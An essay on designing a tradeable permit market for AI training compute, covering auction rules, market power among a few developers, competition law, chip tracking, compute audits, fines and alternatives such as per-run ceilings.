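In both the first and last rows, the wrong firms hold 15 permits, and the loss is $225 million. Montgomery's result that it doesn't matter who holds the permits at the start therefore doesn't hold when one firm is large. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, found support for the result in some real markets but not in others.

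Hahn's result gives free permits another advantage besides winning the industry's support. If permits were given out free based on past training, A would need to buy only 8.75 of them and could save at most $17.5 million by holding down its bid. In the auction, A starts with no permits, and holding down its bid saves it about $100 million. A government would have to weigh this advantage against the race to build up a record of past training.

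No developer in the example is a small firm that accepts the market price, so Hahn's model fits only loosely. Montero reviews attempts to extend it to several large firms and finds them unsatisfying. One assumes that large firms trade mainly with small ones. When the small firms nearly disappear, it predicts that two large firms will hardly trade with each other, which doubles the cost of cutting pollution. Another assumes that every firm is large, but it gives a single answer only because it restricts how firms may bid. Theory suggests that four or five developers could push the price away from its competitive level, but it doesn't establish how far.

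A large firm's power over the price also depends on whether firms can save permits for later years. Montero reports a simulation, from his work with Matti Liski, in which they could. A large firm that began with the whole stock raised the starting price by 55 per cent and the total cost by 28 per cent. A large firm that had to buy everything lowered the starting price by only about 4 per cent, because small sellers waited for a better offer. If compute permits expired each year, sellers could not wait, so large buyers would have more power over the price.

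### An auction that returns part of the money

Montero has also designed an auction in which honest bidding is always a firm's best choice (*A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, Montero 2006, published in 2008). The auction clears at a single price, and then each winner gets a partial refund. After the refund, a firm has paid exactly what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders.

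In the example, B, C and D would want only 100 of the 110 permits if A did not exist. A's first 10 permits therefore take nothing from anyone, and A pays nothing for them. The next 10 would have been worth $5 million each to D, the following 10 $8 million each to C, and the last 20 $10 million each to B. A's net payment is $50 million + $80 million + $200 million = $330 million.

| Developer | Permits | Payment at $12 million each ($ million) | Refund ($ million) | Net payment ($ million) |
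|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 600 | 270 | 330 |
| B | 30 | 360 | 110 | 250 |
| C | 20 | 240 | 20 | 220 |
| D | 10 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 110 | 1,320 | 400 | 920 |

If A dropped its second bid now, it would save $100 million and lose training worth $120 million. A's own bids determine how many permits it wins, but the other developers' bids determine what it pays for each one. A therefore has no reason to hide how much it wants. In Montero's original version, the regulator also uses the bids to set the total number of permits, but he shows that honest bidding is still best when the total is fixed.

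He worked through a case with about as many bidders as a compute auction would have: three pulp and paper mills and two wastewater plants on the Bio-Bio River in Chile. Under a uniform pollution standard, the five would spend $11.7 million a year on cleanup. Under his auction, they would spend $3.8 million on cleanup and $2.5 million on permits after refunds. The refunds range from $38 for the smallest plant to $577,913 for one of the mills.

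In *Tell the Truth or Not?*, Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on 623 students in Malaysia, who played firms in groups of one, two or three. With Montero's refunds, the students almost always reported their emissions truthfully. Those who received free permits exaggerated, and those who paid the full price without a refund understated a little. The experimenters found no sign of collusion. In groups of two or three, however, the full-price version worked just as well overall, which suggests a government might not need refunds. But the simulated regulator issued fewer permits when students understated their emissions, so understating lowered the price less than it would under a fixed limit.

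Montero's refunds give the biggest discount to the biggest buyer. After refunds, A pays $6.6 million per permit and D pays $12 million. D would find that hard to accept, and a competition authority would find it hard to defend. Montero suggests returning more of the money as a lump sum, with each company receiving the average of what the others would have paid if that company had not taken part. That would help small bidders too much. D would get back about $187 million on permits that cost it $120 million, and a fifth company that registered and bid for nothing would receive $230 million.

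The refunds also make it cheaper to keep a rival out. If A again offers $17 million for its last 20 permits, it takes 10 permits from D and pays $15 million for each, which is what they were worth to D. A can get $12 million of value from each by training with it, so excluding D costs A only $30 million, compared with $300 million in the ordinary auction. The refunds remove the extra amount that A would have to pay for all its other permits when it pushes the price up.

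A later paper, *An Auction Mechanism for the Commons*, extends the design to firms that impose costs on one another. Developers could then report how much they would lose if a rival trained a model. But the auction would count A's lost market share as a cost to avoid, even if A's customers left because D offered a better model.

Collusion would also be easy. All four developers could agree that A will bid for the 110 permits and the others for none. A would then take nothing from any other bidder, so it would pay nothing, and the four could divide the permits in private. Montero points out that they would still want to give the permits to whoever valued them most, and that none of them would gain by cheating. He concludes that collusion does little harm to efficiency. This is less reassuring for AI, because the government would lose all its revenue and the developers would decide among themselves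 who may train.

### What happened in small markets

In 2000, governments across Europe auctioned licences for third-generation mobile networks, and some of the auctions had hardly more bidders than licences. The economist Paul Klemperer, who advised the British government on its auction, compared them in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2002). Britain raised about 650 euros per inhabitant and Germany 615, but the Netherlands raised 170, Austria 100 and Switzerland 20.

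Britain offered five licences when it had four established operators, and it reserved the largest licence for a newcomer. At least one newcomer was therefore certain to win, and nine took part. The Netherlands also offered five licences but already had five operators, so newcomers had little hope. Only one, Versatel, seriously competed. Telfort, an established operator, sent Versatel a letter threatening to sue, claiming that it was bidding only to raise its rivals' costs, and Versatel soon gave up.

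Switzerland let companies form joint bids at the last moment, and the number of bidders fell from nine to four. With four licences on sale, they paid little more than the minimum price, which the government had set far too low. In Austria, six companies competed for 12 blocks of spectrum. The largest proposed demand reduction in a newspaper, saying it would be satisfied with two blocks if the others were too. Each company got two soon after the bidding began.

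Germany's auction had almost the same rules as Austria's and drew seven bidders. The two largest operators kept raising the price after they could have settled for two blocks each, apparently hoping to drive out a weaker rival. When they stopped, six companies each won two blocks at a very high price, so a failed attempt to exclude a rival can look like healthy competition. Investors' enthusiasm for telecoms was also fading that year, so the auction rules can't explain all of the difference between countries. Bidders in these auctions could also signal to each other over many rounds, which sealed bids for compute permits would make harder.

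American permits for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer are a closer parallel in another way, because they put a few companies under a binding limit. From July 1989, the EPA gave companies allowances to make or import chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) based on their 1986 production and imports. Only five companies produced CFCs in the United States, and DuPont made about half the supply. Production stayed within the limit and ended for most uses in 1996.

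According to the economist Robert Stavins, 34 participants had made 80 trades by the middle of 1991. But Stavins knew of no study of how much money trading saved. From 1990 Congress also taxed the chemicals, largely to recover the profits that free allowances had created, and the tax may have reduced production more than the allowances did. The case is good evidence that a limit can work with very few producers. We can learn less from it about allowance prices, because companies received roughly the allowances they needed and had little reason to manipulate the price.

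Other small markets have hardly traded. Paper mills and towns on the Fox River in Wisconsin could trade the right to discharge waste, but Montero found a record of only one trade, despite large expected savings. Concentration does not always cause problems, though. Four firms received 43 per cent of the American sulphur allowances for 1995 to 1999, and two studies still found emissions and trading consistent with a competitive market. However, neither study compared prices directly with the cost of cutting emissions, and the market also included hundreds of other plants.

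### Holding limits and minimum prices

The simplest defence against exclusion is a limit on how many permits one developer may hold. In the example, a limit of 50 would let A win its usual 50 permits but stop it from taking D's 10, however much it offered. The right limit is hard to choose, though. With a limit of 40, A would get the same result as when it dropped its second bid, 40 permits at $10 million each, so it might well lobby for that limit.

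The purchase limits used in carbon markets would be far too strict here. RGGI, the north-eastern American market, limits each bidder to 25 per cent of the allowances in an auction, which here would be 27.5 permits. A, B and C would each want the full 27.5 and D would want 20. The total of 102.5 is less than the 110 on sale, so the price would be zero. The permits would be worth about $2,170 million to the developers instead of $2,620 million. A government might accept that loss to keep training runs smaller, but it could do that without an auction.

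Any limit on how many permits one bidder can hold also has to cover companies that act together. Google runs its own frontier developer, rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of Anthropic. A single limit could restrict both companies if the rules counted them as one bidder, but Google would have an interest in how both bid if the rules counted them separately.

A minimum price, or reserve price, works better against low bids. If the government refused to sell for less than $12 million, A would gain nothing by dropping its second bid. The price would stay at $12 million and 10 permits would go unsold, which would keep training further below the limit. But the government would have to know roughly what permits were worth. A minimum of $5 million would guarantee some revenue but still let A push the price down to $10 million. A minimum of $16 million would shut D out even if A did nothing to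 exclude it.

### Permits for newcomers and public resale

A government could also reserve some permits for smaller or newer developers, as Britain reserved a mobile licence. If it set aside 10 permits that only D could buy, A, B and C would compete for the other 100. Those would still sell for $12 million each, and A could no longer exclude D. But D would face no competition and might pay almost nothing, so the government could lose up to $120 million.

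Large companies would be tempted to bid through small ones. In 2015 the US Federal Communications Commission refused $3.3 billion in small-business discounts to two bidders in a spectrum auction, because it found that the satellite company Dish controlled them. Reserving permits for small companies also carries a risk that reserving spectrum licences does not. Another frontier developer would benefit customers, as another mobile operator does, but it would also be one more company whose models someone could steal or misuse. Ten permits are enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A government that limits training for safety might not want to help more companies compete at the frontier.

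Public resale would let developers correct a bad result. After A drops its second bid, B holds 10 permits that it values at $10 million each and A values at $12 million each. If A buys them for $11 million each, the waste disappears. But A then gains $810 million instead of $800 million, so the chance to buy later gives A more reason to hold back in the auction. Resale also wouldn't help D if A had bought permits to keep them from D, because A wouldn't sell.

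The rules could force A to offer its spare permits for sale. Lo and colleagues describe consignment auctions, in which companies that received free permits must offer some of them for sale. The American sulphur market began with such auctions, which helped to establish a price. A compute market could require developers to offer unused permits in a public sale halfway through the year. But A might waste its spare permits on a training run of little value rather than let D have them.

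Anonymous trading might make refusals to sell less common. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a planned exchange for chip time, on which any buyer could resell what it didn't need and hedge funds would keep trade going. A permit exchange could work similarly. With only four or five developers, though, a seller could often guess who was buying, and an investor with 20 permits might be as powerful as a developer.

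### Competition law

American law generally bans agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Developers that promised one another to train less could therefore be sued, even if they only wanted to reduce a danger. A registry that just collects reports carries less of this risk than one whose members are asked to train less. A permit market has a clear advantage over a voluntary pledge here because a law sets the total, so developers do not have to agree on anything, though Congress could also protect a pledge by passing an exemption.

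Developers could not legally discuss their bids, because bid rigging is a crime in the United States. But if each developer drops its second bid because it expects the others to do the same, there is no agreement to prosecute. Exclusion is also hard to prove, because A would say, truthfully, that it bought the extra permits to train with them.

A developer could also obtain a rival's permits by buying the rival. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. For the five developers' computing capacity, the sum is about 2,200, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. An authority would have good reason to look closely at any merger among the five, or at a large private sale of permits between them, although shares of capacity are not the same as shares of sales.

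So few bidders would at least be easier to supervise. An official monitor could compare every bid with the developer's own plans for the year and ask why a company that had booked chips for a large run was bidding for only enough permits for a small one. If the monitor published every bid, developers could use the list to work out how to divide the permits among themselves at a lower price next time, but without the list, outsiders would have to take the monitor's word that the auction was fair.

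## Counting chips and enforcing permits

Permits are worth buying only if developers can't train without them. The government therefore has to measure how much compute each developer used and penalize any developer short of permits by more than the missing permits would have cost. The US Acid Rain Program does both for sulphur dioxide emissions and has had very few violations.

### Smokestack monitors and automatic fines

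A power plant in the programme has instruments in its smokestack that measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas. The plant multiplies the two to calculate its emissions, which it records every hour and reports every quarter. EPA's *Guidance and Fact Sheets* gives the credibility of trading as one reason for this continuous monitoring. When an instrument breaks, the plant must fill the gap with estimates. These get higher the more often the instrument is out of order, so the plant needs more allowances to cover them.

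After each year ends, companies have a grace period in which to buy any allowances they lack. At the deadline, a plant's account must hold at least one allowance for each ton it emitted, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet*. A plant that falls short owes a fine even if the agency has not demanded it. The fine is $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation, which comes to $5,200 for 2026 according to the Federal Register (2025). In addition to paying the fine, the plant must offset the excess under the rules in J. J. Keller's *Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2025).

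Every plant held enough allowances in 2022, according to EPA's *Progress Report Program Compliance and Market Activity*. That was not difficult by then. EPA's *Progress Report* (2021) shows that plants emitted 778,120 tons in 2020 and had about 66 million allowances available, or 85 for each ton. The early years are a better test. All the plants also complied in 1995, when an allowance cost about $129 and the fine was more than 15 times as much.

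A compute market could copy the accounts and fines of emissions trading almost unchanged, but it would be harder to work out how many permits a company needs. Every ton a plant emits needs an allowance, whatever the plant was doing at the time. A chip may train a model in the morning and run one for customers in the afternoon, and only the training needs a permit, so measuring total chip use isn't enough.

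### Where the chips are

Finding the chips is the easier part, because so few companies design and make them. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the capacity in use at any time is less than a year old. A government that started recording sales would cover most of the world's compute within a year and about 90 per cent within two, even without tracing older chips.

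Outsiders now have to estimate chip numbers from company accounts. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue and subtracts networking equipment, software and cloud services to find what customers spent on chips. These estimates are very uncertain, as the range for OpenAI's capacity showed. Invoices and inspections would give a regulator much better figures. Some American rules already require checks on chip sales. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that since January 2026 chipmakers have had to check their customers' identities and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China.

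Chips can also disappear from the record after a sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and each sale is a chance to divert them. The smugglers were evading export controls, not a limit on training, but that many chips could far exceed the limit in the example. If 16 H100s need a week for 10²² FLOP, 450,000 of them could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, 13 times what the 110 permits allow.

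Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He and two colleagues examined five ways to check where a chip is, and found only physical inspections and timed signals good enough. With timed signals, trusted servers send a signal to the chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The researchers would still use inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

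A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could carry out such a check, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

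Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* called tracking infeasible at scale, a claim that now looks less convincing. Its stronger objection is that a chip's location doesn't show how the chip is being used. A chip in Singapore may be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for someone else.

### What the chips did

A count of chips sets an upper bound on training. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform at most about 33 permits' worth in a year. For the largest developers, though, the bound is far too high to be useful. The five American developers had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents between them at the end of 2025. At the same speed, those chips could do all the training that 110 permits allow in about two days, so an auditor would also have to know what they did for the rest of the year.

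*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, proposes that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would give the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the period and the person or account responsible. For research, the company would also record the code and data. For answers to customers, it would record which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the company later trained on the results.

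The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, use AI and human reviewers to sort the work into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In Dean and Larsen's example, research to improve capabilities takes 64 per cent of the compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Another 2 per cent goes to customer traffic that the company also uses for training. Safeguards and other research take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle.

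Converting hours to FLOP is not straightforward. The usual unit is the H100 equivalent, which compares chips by processing speed. But *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that the official speeds of different designs count different kinds of work, and that some designs keep their memory on the chip itself, which changes how quickly data reaches the processor. Suppose the regulator rates a new chip at two H100s but it performs like 2.5. A developer that trained only on the new chip could do 25 per cent more than its permits allowed without breaking a rule, so developers would all want that chip. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish the conversion rates they use, so that others can at least challenge the rates.

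Telling training apart from serving customers is harder still, because both use much the same chips and reinforcement learning includes a lot of ordinary inference. An auditor could check a developer's account by repeating some of the calculations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices on the network cables that record the data passing between chips and make a short digital fingerprint of it. A separate machine with no outside connections could later check the records, for instance by running the same work again. If a developer says that its chips were answering customers, the machine could give the same model the same prompts and check whether the output matches.

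Nobody could repeat everything, so auditors would rely on samples. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe about 30 of the projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a share s of that compute carries the wrong label, the chance that at least one such project appears among the 30 is

1 − (1 − s)³⁰.

An auditor who checks 30 randomly chosen units of compute has a 96 per cent chance of drawing at least one with the wrong label if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only a 26 per cent chance if a hundredth is. The auditor would also have to recognise the project from its description.

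### How soon an audit could work

The most thorough study of the subject, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers agreements between countries that do not trust each other. The researchers judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. The countries would need to install special hardware in data centres and build a shared facility, which both sides had inspected, to analyse the evidence without exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread a large run over many small data centres at little cost. A national regulator has an easier task, because it can send inspectors into any data centre in the country and punish a company that refuses them.

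*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a simpler rule based on thresholds for pre-training compute, so an inspector only has to check whether any single run was too large. Under a shared total, the inspector has to add up all the runs, including small ones that would fall below a threshold.

The tools were still not ready in December 2026. David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in a survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites can confirm that a data centre is off, but the unfinished tools would be needed to let it switch back on. Critics of the AI Futures Project make a similar point about its plan for a deal between the United States and China. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the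 group's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

Money is not the main obstacle to checking compute clusters. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that checks would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report that the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters this year. At 0.1 to 1 per cent, checking those clusters would add between $0.7 billion and $6.7 billion.

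### An error of 6 per cent

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic scheme could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even during a slowdown. How much that error matters depends on what the 6 per cent is a share of.

If the 6 per cent is a share of the compute that needs permits, developers could train 6.6 permits' worth more than the 110 on sale. At $12 million each, those extra permits would have cost them $79 million. The government could cancel this out by selling about 104 permits instead. Or it could copy the rule for broken smokestack monitors and make each developer hold 6 per cent more permits than its logged compute requires. Developer A would then need 53 permits for 50 permits' worth of training, at an extra cost of $36 million.

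The figures in the disclosures, however, are shares of everything a company's chips do. An error of 6 per cent of the five developers' total capacity would be about 1,200 permits' worth of computation in a year, 11 times the limit. Even if the chips reached only a fifth of the speed assumed here, the error would still be 240 permits' worth. An audit with that margin of error could not enforce a limit on final training runs, because those runs are too small a share of the companies' computation.

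Requiring permits for all development compute would reduce the problem. In Dean and Larsen's example, work that improves capabilities takes 66 per cent of the total, including the customer traffic used for training, so an error of six percentage points is about a tenth of that work. If a strict limit reduced the work to 20 per cent, the same error would be almost a third of it. The audit therefore has to become more accurate as the limit gets tighter.

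However the audit measures compute, it must also rule out undeclared chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, treats this as half of the job, since a perfect log of the declared chips is no help if the forbidden work runs on undeclared ones. He argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, including plans that never mention compute, requires both tracking declared chips and ruling out undeclared ones.

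### Chips outside data centres

In Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China first find as many existing chips as they can, move them to licensed data centres and let each other's inspectors in. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects the search to find 98.5 per cent of the chips. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and the countries can trace the rest through sales records.

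Alexander says that, by the group's calculation, a country that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used it for the most dangerous research possible would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A comment quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, apparently from one of the plan's authors, adds that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the deal.

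A hidden project with a thirtieth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would have about 58,000 H100 equivalents, which could do 190 permits' worth of training in a year. If the whole industry were limited to 110 permits, that project could do more training than all the legal developers together. In Plan A, by contrast, the open projects keep growing, so a hidden one falls further behind.

Phones, laptops and gaming computers are a smaller worry for now. Hundreds of their weaker chips do not easily replace one H100 (about $40,000), because they have little memory and slow connections. Alexander writes that the largest training run on widely scattered chips has reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret.

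More efficient training would lower that share. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that needed 5 to 10 per cent of the world's devices would need about 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of them two years later. The number of devices could also rise. At present growth rates, production would reach about twice its current level in the mid-2030s. If production looked likely to reach that level, Plan A would use cap-and-trade for consumer hardware, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or combine the two, with permits for ordinary chips and no limit on redesigned ones.

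These permits would cover the production of chips rather than their use, so an inspector could enforce them by counting the chips that leave the factory. The hard part would be defining a consumer chip. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* found no technical definition that manufacturers could not design around. It recommends keeping the current US distinction, which depends on what the manufacturer designs or markets a chip for.

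### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer trains without one of the permits it needs. It saves the price p, and with probability q the government finds out and imposes a fine F. On average the developer gains nothing if qF is at least as large as p, so the fine must be at least

F = p / q.

If a permit's price is p and the government has a probability q of detecting a missing one, the fine must be at least p / q to remove the expected gain from not buying it. At a price of $12 million and a 0.6 chance of detection, the minimum fine is $20 million for each missing permit. If the developer must also hand over the missing permit afterwards, as power plants do, it saves nothing when the government catches it, and the minimum fine falls to p(1 − q) / q, or $8 million.

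| Chance of detection | Smallest fine ($ million) | Smallest fine if the developer also hands over the permit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 108 |

By the same formula, a 6.5 per cent chance of detection would have been enough to deter cheating in the sulphur market, where the fine was $2,000 and an allowance cost $129. The monitors made detection almost certain.

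A fixed fine becomes too small if permits become more expensive. At a permit price of $24 million, developers would rather risk a $20 million fine than buy permits. The law could instead set the fine as a multiple of the year's clearing price. It would also need a minimum fine, because four bidders can push the price close to zero, which would bring the fine close to zero too.

### What a fine cannot do

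The formula works when a developer could have bought the missing permit and cheated only to save money. In AI, a developer may be unable to buy the permit, either because its rivals refuse to sell or because the run it wants exceeds the ceiling on a single model. Cheating then brings it the whole value of a run it could not have carried out legally.

Suppose such a run needs 40 more permits than the developer has and would be worth $10 billion to it, because it would put the company ahead of its competitors. With a 0.6 chance of detection, the fine would have to be $16.7 billion to deter it, or $417 million for each missing permit, which is 35 times the permit price. A very large company could pay this, but a smaller one might go bankrupt, and a regulator can't collect more than a company owns. A developer that expected the lead to decide the industry's future would value it at far more than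 $10 billion. If the violator were a government, nobody could collect the fine.

Penalties for individuals may work better, because executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies eventually report their compute figures in financial disclosures, where they are liable for false statements. American executives can already go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. The threat of prison would deter deliberate lies more than self-serving decisions about how to classify a project.

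Another suggestion, in *5 Plan A scenarios*, is to hold developers strictly liable for the harm they cause and make them buy insurance. An insurer would charge for a dangerous run before anything went wrong. But damages cannot cover a catastrophe, so the proposal adds punitive damages for smaller accidents to make up for that.

Giving up permits late also does less to undo a violation than it does in a pollution market. A power plant that emits a ton too many this year can emit one fewer next year, but a developer that gives up 40 permits next year keeps the model it trained this year, and can use it to earn money and speed up its research. Plan A relies on the harsher threat that countries would destroy one another's data centres if the deal broke down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that a violator could get the model's weights and the research out just before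 that happened, and start the next race ahead of everyone else.

### Checks before and during a run

Power plants surrender their emissions allowances after the year ends. A compute market could instead require developers to deposit their permits before a training run starts, and the data centre would let them use only the amount of compute those permits cover. Since developers often rent their chips, the data centre's owner could be responsible for checking the deposit, and would face its own fine if it didn't.

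Regular reports would then limit how far a run could exceed its permits. If A spreads 50 permits' worth of training evenly over 100 days, it uses seven permits every two weeks. Accurate logs submitted every two weeks would reveal an overrun before it exceeded seven permits. An annual settlement would reveal it only after A had finished the model and perhaps released it.

The strictest version would build the control into the chips. Plan A would eventually give chips software that lets either the American or the Chinese government halt their work at any time. Until that technology is ready, it would use cruder switches. Either government could then stop a training run however much the model was worth to its developer, so enforcement would not depend on the size of a fine. However, each government could also halt computing for the other's hospitals and banks if they used the same data centres,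 as could a thief who gained control of the switch.

Even when advance checks work well, a mistaken refusal could leave thousands of expensive chips idle while the developer argued its case. The government can refund a mistaken fine, so it would make sense to settle small differences, such as measuring errors, with money. But if a run has no permits, or is far above its deposit, the regulator should be able to stop the chips first and hear the argument afterwards.

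### Customers' data and trade secrets

The logs would contain much information that companies and their customers want to keep private. To check whether chips were really serving customers, an auditor may have to read what the customers wrote. Dean and Larsen would leave out the transcripts of customers whose contracts forbid the developer to keep their data, which protects those customers but makes the chip-hours harder to verify. Research logs are even more sensitive because they contain the code and data a rival would most like to see. A leak could spread better training methods and so loosen the limit for everyone.

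Hardware could reduce how much anyone has to reveal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much compute a job used, or which training techniques, without giving an auditor access to the model's weights. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design, the evidence stays inside an isolated facility and only the result of the check should leave. Both sides must still trust whoever built the facility. Harack and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and expect it to be hardest where armies and intelligence agencies use the same chips.

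In a market with four or five bidders, even publishing each developer's total compute use can reveal too much. If developers published these totals every fortnight, A could see that D was about to run out of permits and charge more for its own, or refuse to sell. A regulator could avoid this by publishing only the industry's total and keeping individual figures confidential until the year's permits had expired.

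Plan A, by contrast, would have companies publish nearly all their AI research while keeping customers' conversations private. Inspectors would then have few trade secrets to steal, and outsiders could help check the logs. But in a permit market, every developer would get more efficient methods as soon as they were published, so the government would have to cut the number of permits faster.

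## Trading compared with equal ceilings, compute shares and licences

A government that can count compute and stop unlicensed runs has alternatives to a permit market. It could give each developer a fixed amount of training and forbid trade, or limit the size of each run. It could also restrict how much of a company's computing goes into improving models, decide case by case, or charge a tax. All of these need monitoring too, so the case for an auction depends on what buying and selling permits would add.

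### What trade adds to equal ceilings

Suppose the government divides the 110 permits equally among the four developers and bans trade. Each gets 27.5 permits, which cover 2.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A uses all of its permits on work worth $30 million per permit, and B uses all of its permits on work worth $25 million per permit. C uses 20 on work worth $20 million per permit and 7.5 on work worth $8 million per permit. D needs only 20. The training is worth $2,172.5 million to the four developers, compared with $2,620 million in the auction, so trade adds $447.5 million, or about a fifth.

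The developers could get the same gain without an auction if the government gave each of them 27.5 free permits and let them trade. The table shows what each would gain, assuming a price of $12 million per permit.

| Developer | Equal ceilings, no trade ($ million) | Equal free permits, with trade ($ million) | Auction, after paying for permits ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 1,050 | 720 |
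| B | 687.5 | 720 | 390 |
| C | 460 | 490 | 160 |
| D | 200 | 360 | 30 |
| Total | 2,172.5 | 2,620 | 1,300 |

All four developers would prefer fixed ceilings to an auction because the auction sends $1,320 million to the treasury, though that money is not lost to society.

With so few traders, one private sale can capture most of the gain from trade. If D sold 17.5 permits to A and nobody else traded, the gain would be $385 million out of a possible $447.5 million. An official who noticed that D had no use for 7.5 of its permits could add $225 million by giving them to A, but D would have little reason to reveal the surplus unless somebody paid it to. The gain also depends on how differently the developers value permits. If all four valued them as B does, each would use its 27.5 and trade would add nothing.

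Both totals include only what training is worth to the developers, not what customers gain. Some of what each developer gains may also be business taken from another. The auction total assumes honest bids, and falls to $2,600 million if A drops its second bid to lower the price.

The most important omission is harm to everyone else. Trade lets A carry out a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2.75 × 10²⁶. If harm rises with the square of a run's compute and each developer puts all its permits into one run, trade raises the total harm by 46 per cent. The extra harm would outweigh the gain from trade if the expected harm under equal ceilings were more than about $970 million a year, roughly equivalent to a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster. If harm is proportional to compute, trade raises it by only 7 per cent, because somebody now uses D's spare permits.

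### A ceiling on every run

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid large runs instead of rationing them. Under their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would rule out training even models well behind today's frontier.

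The researchers chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the ceiling too high could be disastrous. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once one does, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how companies trained new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks.

Better training methods would gradually make a fixed ceiling less effective, so the draft restricts research too. The researchers warn that if this progress continued uninterrupted, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They would also interview AI researchers,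 which is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The researchers concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". A permit market could avoid such restrictions by issuing fewer permits each year, but it would have no protection against a sudden jump in efficiency between reductions.

They also reject a voluntary register of chips because some owners would refuse to join, and China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

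Trade would work against this plan. The plan is meant to keep any single model from becoming too capable, and a developer that could buy another's allowance could train a bigger model. The draft does not limit the total compute used by all runs. If the authorities approved 1,100 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, the runs would use as much compute as the 110 permits.

Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a thousand times higher and so would affect only runs larger than any in the example. He wants the few companies that make AI chips to build the limits into the hardware, much as phone makers build in security features. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He aims to leave room for powerful tools that people can still control.

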